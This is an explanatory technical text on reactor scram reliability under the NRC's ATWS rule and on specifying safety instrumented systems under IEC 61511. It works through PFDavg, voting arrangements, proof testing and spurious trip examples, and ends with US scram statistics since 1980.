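Regulators had worried about failed scrams for years before Browns Ferry. They call the problem an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS). The NRC's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* (10 CFR 50.62) defines this as a disturbance that a plant should expect during its lifetime, such as a turbine trip, followed by a failure of the reactor trip system. The NRC adopted the rule in 1984, and it applies to all US commercial light-water reactors except those permanently shut down.

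The rule requires backup equipment that differs from the ordinary trip system. Every pressurized-water reactor must have a separate means of tripping the turbine and starting the auxiliary feedwater pumps, which keep the steam generators supplied with water. This helps remove heat from the reactor without inserting any rods. Meanwhile, the reactor's power falls because its water becomes hotter and less dense, which makes it worse at sustaining the chain reaction.

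Plants built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a second, diverse scram system, but Westinghouse plants do not. Middle South Utilities' *Compliance with 10CFR50.62 Reduction of Risk from Anticipated Transients Without Scram Events* (1988) lists all three requirements for Waterford 3, a Combustion Engineering plant in Louisiana: the scram system, the turbine trip and the automatic start of emergency feedwater.

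Boiling-water reactors must have another set of valves for releasing the scram air, a system that pumps boron solution into the reactor, and an automatic trip of the recirculation pumps. Stopping those pumps lets more steam bubbles collect in the core, which lowers the power. At Browns Ferry 3, extra air valves would not have helped, because the scram valves had already opened and the discharge pipes were full. Boron would have worked, because it absorbs neutrons wherever the rods are.

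The rule requires diversity in the second scram system only from the sensor output to the device that interrupts power to the rods. The two systems can therefore share sensors, and they drop the same rods. The NRC later reviewed the rule and concluded that it had reduced the risk at a reasonable cost, but thought that uncertainty about the reliability of protection systems might deserve more attention.

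### How often a scram fails

Engineers working for the NRC at the Idaho national laboratory tried to estimate the protection system's reliability from operating experience. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) covers Westinghouse plants from 1984 to 1995. The reactors had 1,845 unplanned trips in that period, and the protection system as a whole never failed.

The absence of failures in 1,845 demands is reassuring but gives only a rough idea of how likely a failure is. A standard statistical method for such cases starts by assuming half a failure, which gives a failure probability of 0.5 / 1,846, or about 1 in 3,700 demands. The true figure could be far lower. Including tests of the complete system raised the number of demands to 5,107 and lowered the estimate to about 1 in 10,000.

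Eide and colleagues built a fault tree, a diagram of all the combinations of component failures that would prevent a scram. They took the failure rates from maintenance and incident records, which cover many more tests of single parts than of the whole system. The same programme applied the method to boiling-water reactors over the same years, and the results are in the NRC's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*.

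| | Westinghouse | General Electric |
|---|---|---|
| Records examined | About 15,000 | About 7,000 |
| Chance of failure on demand, automatic scram only | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 45,000) | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 170,000) |
| 90% uncertainty range | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Share due to common cause | About 95% | Nearly 100% |
| Chance of failure if operators can also scram | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

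The Westinghouse results show why common causes matter. Each train has one circuit card that switches off the undervoltage coil, and the card's estimated chance of failing on demand is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. If the two cards failed independently, both would fail about once in 9 million demands. Eide and colleagues attributed 46% of all scram failures to the two cards failing together, which comes to about once in 100,000 demands. This common-cause estimate is nearly 90 times the independent one, even though it implies that only about 3% of card failures affect both cards. The estimate drew on a 1989 event in which maintenance work damaged both cards at a plant that was shut down at the time.

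An operator with a scram button reduces the estimated chance of failure by about 75% in the Westinghouse plants, because the button's signal bypasses those cards. The reduction is only about 55% in the General Electric plants, where the main concern is the solenoid valves that release the air, because pressing the button cannot free a stuck valve. In 1984, unsuitable material in the valve seats affected all of these valves at one plant. According to the NRC summary, regular tests, which covered a tenth of the rods every four months, helped catch such problems before they became catastrophic.

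These estimates depend heavily on judgement about common-cause failures, which are rare and hard to count. The data also begin in 1984, so they exclude the events at Browns Ferry and Salem. There is a case for leaving those events out, since the plants had fixed the faults behind them, and the discharge pipes now account for less than 1% of the General Electric total in the models. But before 1980, few people would have considered the discharge pipes a major risk. The estimates are probably reasonable for the kinds of failure that engineers already know about, but may be too low once unknown kinds are included.

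A reliable scram greatly reduces the risk of core damage. The NRC manual cites risk assessments in which core damage would be 1,300 times as likely at the Surry plant, and 450 times as likely at Sequoyah, if the protection system never worked.

### Software in the protection system

The older Westinghouse systems used about 750 relays with 4,000 contacts. Solid-state cards replaced many of these, and some plants later installed computers to process the sensor signals. Computers can test themselves continuously, but software creates a new kind of common-cause failure. Four channels that run the same program contain the same mistakes. A plant condition that exposes a mistake in one channel is likely to expose it in all four, so adding a fifth channel with the same program would not prevent this failure.

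Eide and colleagues found almost the same reliability, 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, for Westinghouse plants with a digital system called Eagle-21. This is weak evidence about fully digital protection, because Eagle-21 replaced only the signal processing, and most of the estimated risk came from other parts.

Regulators have mainly responded by asking for diversity. Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1997), an applicant with a computer-based trip system should analyse how the plant would cope if a common fault disabled it. For each accident in the safety analysis, the plant should have at least two ways to respond that start from different measurements. A manual response can count if there is enough time for it. New designs should also let operators start critical safety functions by hand.

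The BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor by GE Hitachi, carries this approach further. Canada's nuclear regulator licensed construction of the first one, at Darlington in Ontario, in April 2025. *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 7* (2025), which GE Hitachi wrote for British regulators, describes a primary, a diverse and an anticipatory protection system. The primary system is in the highest safety class. The diverse system is one class below and has its own list of signals that can start it, and it should still act if a software fault disables the primary system.

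GE Hitachi also tries to reduce what the software must do. The reactor's cooling relies largely on natural forces such as gravity, so the plant needs fewer automatic safety functions, and in the accidents it is designed for, operators need not act for 72 hours. A simpler program is easier to check, though checking cannot show that it has no faults. The Darlington reactor is not due to run until around 2030, so there is no operating record yet to test the design against.

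## How safety instrumented systems are specified under IEC 61511

IEC 61511 prescribes a procedure for working out which trips a plant needs and how reliable each must be, and for keeping them that reliable while the plant runs. It does not list required trips, because refineries and chemical works differ much more from one another than nuclear plants do, and a large refinery or chemical works can have hundreds of trips, each for its own hazard. A reactor vendor, by contrast, can analyse one protection system and build it at many plants.

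The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016 and amended in 2017, is still in force in late 2026. In February, IEC (2026) published a pack labelled "IEC 61511:2026", but it only bundles the existing parts. IEC (2016) gives 2026 as the stability date of the first part, meaning that the committee planned to keep the text unchanged until then, so a revision may come soon. The parent standard, IEC 61508, covers safety electronics in all industries. Its third edition should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

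The procedure is known as the safety life cycle. In outline, the plant's owner and contractors have to:

1. Identify the hazards, and estimate how often each could cause an accident and how bad it would be.
2. Decide how much each safeguard must reduce the risk, and which tasks to give to the safety instrumented system (SIS).
3. Write a safety requirements specification for those tasks.
4. Design and program the SIS, and calculate whether its hardware is reliable enough.
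5. Install it, and test the finished system against the specification before start-up.
6. Operate, test and repair it, and keep records of its failures.
7. Analyse every change before making it, and go back to the earliest step that the change affects.

Independent assessors must also review the work. The first edition required this review only before start-up, and the second also requires periodic reviews during operation. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, singles this out as a major change.

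### How much risk reduction a trip must provide

The first step is often a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through the plant's drawings pipe by pipe and asks what could make each flow or pressure depart from its intended value. The team uses a list of guide words to avoid considering only the failures it already has in mind. A chart by the instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs includes "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". For the gas furnace in the earlier example, "more pressure" would lead the team to consider the stuck regulator and the explosion that could follow 30 seconds later.

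Suppose the regulator sticks open once in 10 years. (The furnace figures in this section are invented.) The team cannot assume a much better record, because IEC (2003) does not let a plant claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. A relief valve on the gas pipe can vent the excess gas outdoors, and the team expects it to fail one time in 10. Without a trip, the furnace would then explode about once in 100 years. If the company tolerates one explosion in 50,000 years, the highest acceptable probability that the trip fails on demand is

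PFD = tolerable frequency / (demand frequency × chance that the other safeguards fail)

= 0.00002 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.002

The trip must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 500. Engineers call this method layer of protection analysis, but the standard also permits other methods, including qualitative ones.

The team gives no credit for an alarm, because 30 seconds is too short to rely on an operator. According to Derbyshire, the second edition also limits the credit a plant can claim for an ordinary control system, one that does not meet IEC 61511, to a risk reduction of at most 10. If that system caused the demand, the plant can count only one further safeguard within it.

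Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. IEC gives the example of material that plugs a relief valve and might also plug the sensors. If dirt in the furnace's gas could plug both, explosions would be more frequent than calculated.

The standard sorts safety instrumented functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), defined by the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg):

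| Level | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | Over 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | Over 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | Over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | Over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The specification for the furnace trip should give the required PFDavg of 0.002 as well as the level, SIL 2, because the level alone is too loose. A trip with a PFDavg of 0.009 is also SIL 2, but it would allow an explosion about once every 11,000 years, more than four times the tolerable frequency.

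A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to valve. A transmitter on its own cannot have one, although its manufacturer can state the highest SIL of function it is suitable for. SIL 4 functions are rare in process plants. The IEC advises designers to change the process or add other safeguards rather than rely on one, because such high reliability is hard to achieve and maintain.

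For a function that has to act more than about once a year, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour rather than PFDavg. SIL 2, for example, means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ an hour. PFDavg is the wrong measure for such a function because a demand would probably come before a yearly test could find a hidden failure, so accidents would happen nearly as often as the function failed.

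### What the specification contains

Kenexis counts 29 items in the clause on the safety requirements specification. They include the safe state, the likely causes of a demand, the setpoint, the response time, the SIL, the interval between tests, the reaction to internal faults, the reset method, and the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips. For the furnace, the core of the specification might read: "When the gas pressure at the burners reaches 1.5 bar, close the main fuel valves within 6 seconds, with a PFDavg of no more than 0.002."

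The specification must be worded so that the designer knows what counts as success. In IEC's example of a heater supplied with steam, "shut off the steam" is usually too vague. One plant may only need the flow reduced to a tenth within a minute, while another may need a tight seal within seconds. The same guidance recommends leaving out actions that only help production, such as preparing the plant for a fast restart. Each extra device that must work adds to the calculated chance of failure and to the cost.

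Derbyshire complains that many specifications read like reports. He describes a technician testing a trip who has to get through 25 pages of project history before reaching the technical details, and may well stop consulting the document. The second edition of IEC 61511 requires a specification to be clear and precise, which the first edition only suggested.

### Calculating PFDavg

Suppose each pressure transmitter has a dangerous undetected failure rate, λ, of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in 57 years. "Dangerous" means the failure prevents the trip, and "undetected" means no automatic check reveals it. For example, a transmitter stuck at 1 bar stays unnoticed until there is a demand for the trip or a proof test, which is a deliberate check for hidden faults.

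At a time *t* after a successful test, the probability that the transmitter has failed is approximately λt. This probability rises in a straight line from zero to λT, where T is the time between tests, so its average is half the final value:

PFDavg = λT / 2 = (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760) / 2 = 8.8 × 10⁻³

One transmitter tested yearly thus falls just inside the SIL 2 range, but well short of the furnace's target. If either of two transmitters can trip the furnace (1oo2), the trip is prevented only when both have failed. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the year. This is more than the square of the single transmitter's average, because both transmitters are most likely to have failed late in the year. With two-out-of-three voting (2oo3), any two failures prevent the trip, and there are three possible pairs, so the average is three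 times as high, or (λT)².

Assuming that channels fail independently is too optimistic, because one frost can freeze the pressure-sensing tubes of all the transmitters, and one technician can miscalibrate them all. The usual correction assumes that a fraction β of failures disables every channel together, which adds βλT/2 to the average probability of failure on demand. The table uses a β of 5%, while Eide and colleagues' estimate for circuit cards in Westinghouse reactors implied about 3%.

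| Arrangement | Simplified formula | Independent part | Common-cause part | PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transmitter | λT/2 | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | None | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 1oo2 | (λT)²/3 + βλT/2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2oo3 | (λT)² + βλT/2 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Common causes account for about 80% of the 1oo2 figure and 60% of the 2oo3 figure, although they make up only one failure in 20. Adding a third transmitter to the 1oo2 pair, so that any one of three can trip the furnace, lowers PFDavg only to 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. Halving β for the original pair lowers it to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. A designer who already has two channels therefore gains more by making them different, or by having different people calibrate them, than by adding a third.

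The same effect limits what a plant gains from a second complete trip system. In an IEC example, one system has a PFDavg of 3.05 × 10⁻⁴, which reduces the risk by a factor of about 3,300. The theoretical factor of 10 million for two identical copies is meaningless because they share technology, specifications and maintenance. Pairing the first system with a simple relay system that reduces the risk by a factor of 130 gives a theoretical factor of about 430,000. IEC considers this more feasible because the two systems have less in common, but still expects the true figure to be lower.

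The transmitters are only part of the furnace's trip. The logic solver might add 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. If a fuel valve fails dangerously at 3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, a single valve has a PFDavg of 1.3 × 10⁻², more than six times the target for the whole trip. Two valves in series, either of which can stop the gas, bring this down to 8.9 × 10⁻⁴. With 1oo2 transmitters, the total is

5.4 × 10⁻⁴ + 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ + 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.5 × 10⁻³

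This meets the target of 2 × 10⁻³. With 2oo3 transmitters the total is 1.7 × 10⁻³, which also meets the target, so designers can choose 2oo3 to reduce spurious trips.

### Proof tests

A proof test has to cover every part of the trip. On the furnace, a technician might isolate a transmitter from the gas pipe, apply 1.5 bar with a hand pump, and check that both valves close completely and in time. IEC 61511 requires a written procedure and a record of the results, such as the condition in which the technician found and left the equipment. The "as found" result is more informative because it shows whether the trip would have worked the day before.

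Testing every two years instead of every year doubles the PFDavg of a single transmitter, to 1.8 × 10⁻², and raises the 1oo2 figure from 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻³. A plant that can test only during its planned shutdowns, perhaps every three years, may therefore need more redundancy than one that tests annually.

The formulas also assume that a test finds every fault. PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) lists test coverage, along with common causes and automatic diagnostics, among the factors that the simplest equations leave out. If the yearly test finds only 90% of a transmitter's dangerous faults, and the other 10% remain until the plant replaces it after 10 years, then

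PFDavg = 0.9 × (λ × 1 year) / 2 + 0.1 × (λ × 10 years) / 2 = 1.7 × 10⁻²

The 10% of faults that are hard to find contribute more than the other 90% combined, and the transmitter no longer reaches SIL 2. Tests can miss faults in valves too. Some valves cannot be closed while the process is running, and for these IEC suggests testing at least as far as the solenoid that controls the valve. This test would miss a valve that has rusted open.

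Plants also postpone tests, sometimes because they are short of staff. The second edition requires a procedure for reviewing and approving postponements, and Derbyshire thinks the plant should also have to show that it still has enough risk reduction until the test is done.

### Fault tolerance and separation

Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous hardware faults a subsystem can have and still do its job. A single transmitter has a tolerance of zero, while 1oo2 and 2oo3 arrangements each have a tolerance of one. The standard sets a minimum for each SIL, so a plant cannot justify using a single device solely by citing a very low failure rate. Iddir (2015) explains the minimum as a practical response to doubts about the reliability data, and the IEC gives much the same reason.

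The minimum fault tolerance has become less strict since the 2003 edition, when sensors and valves normally needed a fault tolerance of one for SIL 2 and two for SIL 3, though devices with a good record could qualify for one less. According to a chart by PR electronics, the current minimum is zero for SIL 2 functions with infrequent demands, one for SIL 3 and two for SIL 4. The furnace could therefore have a single transmitter under this rule, and it needs two only to meet the PFDavg target. Derbyshire welcomes the change because it matches a method in IEC 61508 that relies on failure data from users. However, the change makes the quality of those data more important.

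The standard also requires enough separation between the SIS and ordinary control. IEC's guidance allows the two to share a device if the accident frequency stays tolerable. The furnace would not meet that condition if its regulator and trip shared a transmitter. A transmitter that froze at a low reading would open the regulator and disable the trip. At 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, this would happen about once in 57 years, and the relief valve would fail to prevent an explosion one time in 10. The furnace would therefore explode about once in 570 years, nearly 90 times the tolerable frequency. The guidance concludes that sharing a single sensor is difficult to justify even at SIL 1.

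Separate devices of the same make lack diversity, but maintenance staff are less likely to make mistakes with equipment they know. The guidance accepts such devices up to SIL 3, provided the designers have considered common causes of failure.

### When the system detects its own fault

Diagnostics can find some faults within seconds, before a proof test or a demand reveals them. For example, the logic solver can compare three transmitters, use the middle reading, and raise an alarm for the transmitter that disagrees. If they read 1.0, 1.0 and 0 bar, the middle reading is 1.0, while the average would be a misleading 0.67.

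The plant now has to choose between tripping and repairing. The rules in the 2003 text depend on what protection remains:

- If the subsystem can tolerate a fault, the plant may keep running during the repair. If the repair takes longer than the reliability calculation assumed, the plant must move to a safe state.
- If the function depends entirely on the faulty part, the plant may keep running only with other measures that reduce the risk at least as much as the healthy SIS did. The same time limit applies.
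- If a part without a backup serves a function that acts continuously, the plant must move to a safe state before an accident can happen.

Suppose one of the furnace's two transmitters fails and the repair takes 72 hours. The regulator has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of sticking open in that time. With one transmitter, the trip has a PFDavg of just under 0.01, and the relief valve still works nine times out of ten. The chance of an explosion during the repair is about 8 in 10 million, so it seems reasonable to keep the furnace running.

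If both transmitters fail, the chance over the same 72 hours is about 8 in 100,000, four times what the company tolerates in a whole year. The temporary replacement for the trip, which IEC 61511 calls a compensating measure, might be a person at the fuel valve watching a separate gauge. But that person would have to fail only once or twice in 1,000 attempts, which nobody could credibly claim, so the furnace should shut down.

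When a sensor fails, operators sometimes have an option besides tripping the plant or carrying on as before. Ed Marszal of Kenexis describes a sulphur recovery unit in which a refinery burns waste hydrogen sulphide, with pure oxygen added to the air to increase throughput. Too much oxygen can set fire to the catalyst, and a high-temperature trip guards against this. If the temperature sensor fails, a trip might force the whole refinery to slow down or stop, but carrying on as before would leave the catalyst without this protection. Marszal suggests cutting off the pure oxygen and running on air alone until someone repairs the sensor.

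The assumed repair time may be unrealistic. Marszal finds that almost everyone uses 72 hours for everything, which may be fine for a plant with spare parts and technicians on site but not for an offshore platform. Derbyshire has seen claims of eight hours, which he considers often too optimistic. The second edition requires plants to identify the spare parts they need and keep them available.

### Changes and operating records

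A change to the plant can invalidate the calculation even if the SIS stays the same. If new burners or a cheaper regulator made the furnace's gas pressure run away once in two years instead of once in 10, explosions would be five times as frequent, even though the trip was as reliable as before. The standard therefore requires plants to record how often each trip has to act and compare this with the original assumption.

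Before changing the SIS, the plant must analyse the effect on safety, obtain authorization, and plan how to test the result. For a new setpoint, for example, engineers must revisit the hazard analysis and the response-time calculation. According to Derbyshire, the second edition requires a full validation as well as a proof test after any change to the application program. This is expensive for a one-line edit, but an error in that line can completely disable a trip.

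### How far to trust the calculated level

A PFDavg is only as accurate as the failure rates used to calculate it. In a 2020 report on the second edition, IEC calls overly optimistic data, taken from conditions unlike those in the plant, a common concern. Derbyshire has seen reliability claims with no supporting evidence. Redundancy increases the effect of such errors on PFDavg. If the true failure rate of the furnace's transmitters is three times the assumed rate, PFDavg triples for a single transmitter, quadruples for the 1oo2 pair and rises more than fivefold for the 2oo3 group.

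Operating experience can correct the rates, but only slowly. The 2003 text calls for enough experience to support a claimed failure rate with at least 70% confidence. For a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, this takes about 69 transmitter-years without a dangerous failure, or twice as many with one failure. A plant with three such transmitters would need at least 23 years. In practice, plants have to pool their data or use data from elsewhere, which may come from transmitters in cleaner gas or a milder climate.

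A more serious criticism is that the calculation covers mainly random hardware failures and leaves out systematic failures, which are mistakes in the specification, software or maintenance. If someone specified a setpoint of 2.5 bar for the furnace when the flames lift off at 2 bar, the transmitters, logic and valves could work perfectly and pass every proof test but still act too late. If one specification in 100 contained a mistake that defeats the trip, the average probability of failure across many plants would be at least 0.01, more than six times the 0.0015 calculated for the furnace's hardware.

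Some evidence suggests that such mistakes are common. When Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving control systems, it attributed 15 mainly to the specification and seven to changes made after commissioning. The sample is small and includes ordinary control systems, so these proportions may not hold for safety systems. They still suggest that most incidents have causes that the hardware calculation does not address.

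A note in the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 says that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively, and the guidance adds that diagnostics may miss software bugs. The standard relies on competent staff, independent reviews, testing, and control of changes to manage these failures. The 2020 report states that the second edition reinforced the need to design for safety management "rather than a narrow focus on a calculation". An ABB brochure likewise says that a SIL claim needs evidence about systematic failures and redundancy as well as the target number.

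For software, the standard favours restricted programming languages, such as ladder diagrams, which give programmers fewer opportunities to make mistakes. Programmers test each module and then the whole program with its hardware. The 2003 edition applied the same programming rules to SIL 1, 2 and 3. When a plant adapted a general-purpose controller for SIL 2, that edition also required an assessment to confirm that the system used no artificial intelligence and did not reconfigure itself.

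These measures are sensible, and it is hard to see what else a standard could require, since nobody can predict the rate of mistakes in an unwritten specification. But the 2020 report warns of a "checklist mentality", in which a project team produces the required documents without useful content. The procedures also do not give the probability that a serious mistake remains, so the furnace's PFDavg of 0.0015 applies only if people have specified, programmed and maintained the trip correctly.

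## Failing to trip and tripping needlessly

The PFDavg of 0.0015 calculated for the furnace covers only failures on demand, not spurious trips. Making one of these errors rarer often makes the other more common.

A spurious trip stops production at once, so everyone on site knows about it. A trip that would fail on demand looks the same as a healthy one until somebody tests it or needs it. A plant manager may see many spurious trips in a career and never see a failure on demand, and so may be tempted to worry only about spurious trips.

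### Moving the setpoint

Suppose the highest gas pressure on an ordinary day averages 1.1 bar, with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, and follows a normal distribution. (The furnace figures in this section are again invented.) With a setpoint of 1.3 bar, the furnace would trip needlessly on 2.3% of days, or about eight times a year. With the 1.5 bar setpoint used so far, it would trip needlessly about once in 86 years. Real pressures reach extremes more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the real interval would be shorter, but the improvement would still be large.

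Raising the trip point from 1.3 to 1.5 bar delays the trip by only about 2 seconds when the regulator sticks open. Raising it to 2.5 bar would use up most of the time to spare and prevent hardly any more needless trips. The choice is harder in a plant that normally operates close to dangerous conditions, because avoiding needless trips there always means giving up some protection.

### Voting and false signals

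Instrument failures can also cause needless trips. In a k-out-of-n (koon) arrangement, the plant trips when at least k of n channels call for it. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that such a group can still trip after n − k channels have failed dangerously, and that it avoids a spurious trip if no more than k − 1 channels give a false signal.

With n channels, the number of dangerous failures a system tolerates and the number of false signals it tolerates always add up to n − 1. With two channels, the designer therefore has to choose between tolerating one dangerous failure (1oo2) and one false signal (2oo2). As in the reactor systems, 2oo3 tolerates one of each, and 2oo4 tolerates a second dangerous failure as well.

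To put numbers on this, assume that each channel gives a false trip signal at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in 57 years, and that a technician repairs it within 24 hours. With 1oo2, either channel can trip the furnace, so spurious trips come twice as often. With 2oo3, a spurious trip requires a second false signal before the technician has repaired the first channel. The first failure comes at a rate of 3λ, and the chance that one of the other two channels fails in the next 24 hours is 2λ × 24. The spurious trip rate (STR) is therefore

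STR = 3λ × (2λ × 24) = 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is one spurious trip in about 200,000 years, which nobody should believe, because one lightning strike or lost power supply can produce false signals in every channel. If a fraction β of false signals has such a shared cause, Lundteigen and Rausand's formula for k of 2 or more is

STR = n × C(n − 1, k − 1) × [(1 − β)λ]ᵏ × MTTRᵏ⁻¹ + βλ

MTTR is the mean time to repair, and C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 other channels that must fail. For 1oo2 the rate is (2 − β)λ, slightly less than 2λ, because a shared failure trips the furnace once instead of twice.

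| Arrangement | Spurious trips per hour, independent failures | Spurious trips per hour, 5% common cause | Average interval with common cause | PFDavg with 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 57 years | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 1oo2 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 29 years | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2oo2 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years | 1.7 × 10⁻² |
| 2oo3 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
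| 2oo4 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last column keeps the earlier assumptions of yearly tests and a dangerous failure rate that is also 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Compared with a single channel, 2oo3 fails on demand about a twelfth as often and trips needlessly a twentieth as often. 2oo4 fails on demand slightly less often than 2oo3 and trips needlessly just as often.

The factor of 20 is 1/β, so it depends almost entirely on the assumed β of 5%. With a β of 10%, the improvement would be tenfold. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems* warns that people often assume a value for β, and that few outside the nuclear industry have systematically checked it against field experience. Lundteigen and Rausand add that false signals may need a different β from dangerous failures. For example, a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close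 early. The formulas are still under discussion. A later paper, *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, reports weaknesses in them and proposes replacements.

### What the extra channels cost

More channels mean more instruments to buy, calibrate and repair. If each channel has one safe and one dangerous failure every 57 years, a single channel needs a repair about once every 29 years, a group of three about once every 10 years, and a group of four about once every 7 years. The plant also needs three or four times as many tests, and a technician can trip the plant by mistake during any of them.

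Voting on the transmitters does nothing for the valves. Either of the furnace's two fuel valves can stop it by closing when it shouldn't. If each valve does this at the same rate as a transmitter gives false signals, the valves alone cause a needless shutdown about every 29 years. Changing the transmitters from 1oo2 to 2oo3 then lengthens the average interval for the whole trip from 15 years to 28, far less than the table suggests. Over a 20-year life, the chance of at least one spurious trip falls from about 75% to 50%. (This leaves out the logic solver.)

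Lundteigen and Rausand's example, a system that protects a pipeline from high pressure, has the same imbalance, with 2oo4 transmitters and 1oo2 valves. A designer could arrange several valves so that no single one can block or cause the trip, but large valves cost much more than transmitters.

### Spurious trips in process plants

Needless trips have causes other than random instrument failures. Lundteigen and Rausand include false demands, such as when sunlight or a welder's harmless flame sets off a flame detector. Some systems also trip the plant when their diagnostics detect an internal fault. Human errors and the loss of utilities such as instrument air can also cause needless trips.

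Separate terms describe needless activation at each level. A "spurious operation" is one element acting without a demand, a "spurious trip" is the whole safety function doing so, and a "spurious shutdown" stops part or all of the process. One false signal in a two-out-of-three (2oo3) group is a spurious operation that leaves the plant running, so a plant that recorded only its shutdowns would miss many early signs of trouble.

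Process plants have no public count of trips comparable to the NRC's count of scrams, and the published work is mostly about causes and formulas. By a rough calculation, a refinery with 300 safety functions that each trip needlessly once in 30 years would have about 10 spurious trips a year, although many would stop only one unit.

IEC 61508 classes the failures that cause needless trips as safe, while OREDA, an offshore industry database of equipment failures, classes them as critical because they interrupt production. A technical report from ISO, the international standards body, calls for designers to balance safety against production and to show the balance by analysis. IEC 61511 requires designers to consider the spurious trip rate but, according to Lundteigen and Rausand, does not specify how.

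### American scrams since 1980

Reactors have a much better record. *1983 Reactor Trip Statistics* (Eisenhut, 1984) counted 499 unplanned trips at 77 American plants in 1983, an average of 6.5 per plant, with 21 at one plant. The American fleet averaged 41 scrams a year from 2021 to 2025, according to NRC reports compiled in NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*. The fleet has 95 reactors (Nuclear News, *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors*, 2026), so the recent rate is about 0.4 per reactor per year, a fifteenth of the 1983 rate.

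| Period | Scrams per reactor per year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1982 | 5.5 | Automatic |
| 1983 | 6.5 | Automatic (5.6) and manual (0.9) |
| 1989, projected from January to July | Under 2 | Automatic |
| Fiscal year 1999 | 0.64 | Automatic, reactor critical |
| Fiscal year 2008 | 0.29 | Automatic, reactor critical |
| 2021–2025 | 0.4 | Automatic and manual |
| 2026, to 10 November | 0.2 | Automatic and manual |

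The 1980–1982 and 1989 figures come from letters by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident. They appear in Taylor (1989), *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*. The figures for 1999 and 2008 are from the NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*. At the pace so far, 2026 would end with about 22 scrams, though a single good year may be due to chance.

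The counts are not perfectly comparable. In 1984, the trade press reported that scrams had risen from 5.5 to 6.5 per plant. INPO objected that the second number included manual trips and start-up tests, and that automatic scrams had fallen. The NRC's present count, explained in its *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, also depends on staff judgement about whether a shutdown was planned and whether the reactor was critical. Still, leaving out every 1983 trip below 15% power lowers that year's rate only to 5.0, so differences in definition cannot explain most of the fall.

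The age of the fleet explains a little of it. The fleet included many new plants in 1983, and plants in their first two years of commercial operation averaged 14.5 trips that year. Without the unusually trip-prone new plants, the average was still 5.4.

Most of the improvement probably came from fixing the equipment that had been disturbing reactor operation. INPO teams visited plants with few scrams, and *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants* describes the resulting list of over 100 changes to design, operation, training and maintenance. The design changes mainly made the feedwater, turbine-generator and electrical systems more reliable. The same work found that scram rates differed widely between plants of similar design and age, which suggests that many scrams were avoidable.

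In 1985, an industry council committed every American nuclear utility to reducing unplanned scrams. *Reducing boiling water reactor scram frequency* describes how owners of boiling-water reactors formed a committee to exchange information, and later added studies of system design. By 1988, automatic scrams per reactor had fallen by a factor of 3.5 from their 1980 level. Utilities also set numerical goals for 1990.

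They had good financial reasons. Reactors now take about 11 days on average to return to full power after a scram, according to NukeWorker. A 1,000 MW reactor that produced nothing for 11 days would lose 264,000 MWh, worth over $10 million at an assumed $40 per MWh. Some of that time goes on repairs that the plant would have needed anyway, so the scram itself causes only part of the loss.

### How many scrams answered a real hazard

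In Eisenhut's figures for 1983, equipment malfunctions alone caused 40% of trips, personnel activities played a part in another 47%, and operators started the remaining 13% by hand. Of the equipment trips, 82% were real challenges to the protection system, as were 73% of those related to personnel. Out of about 500 trips, that makes about 335 real challenges, 100 spurious trips and 65 manual trips, so about three-quarters of the automatic trips had a real cause.

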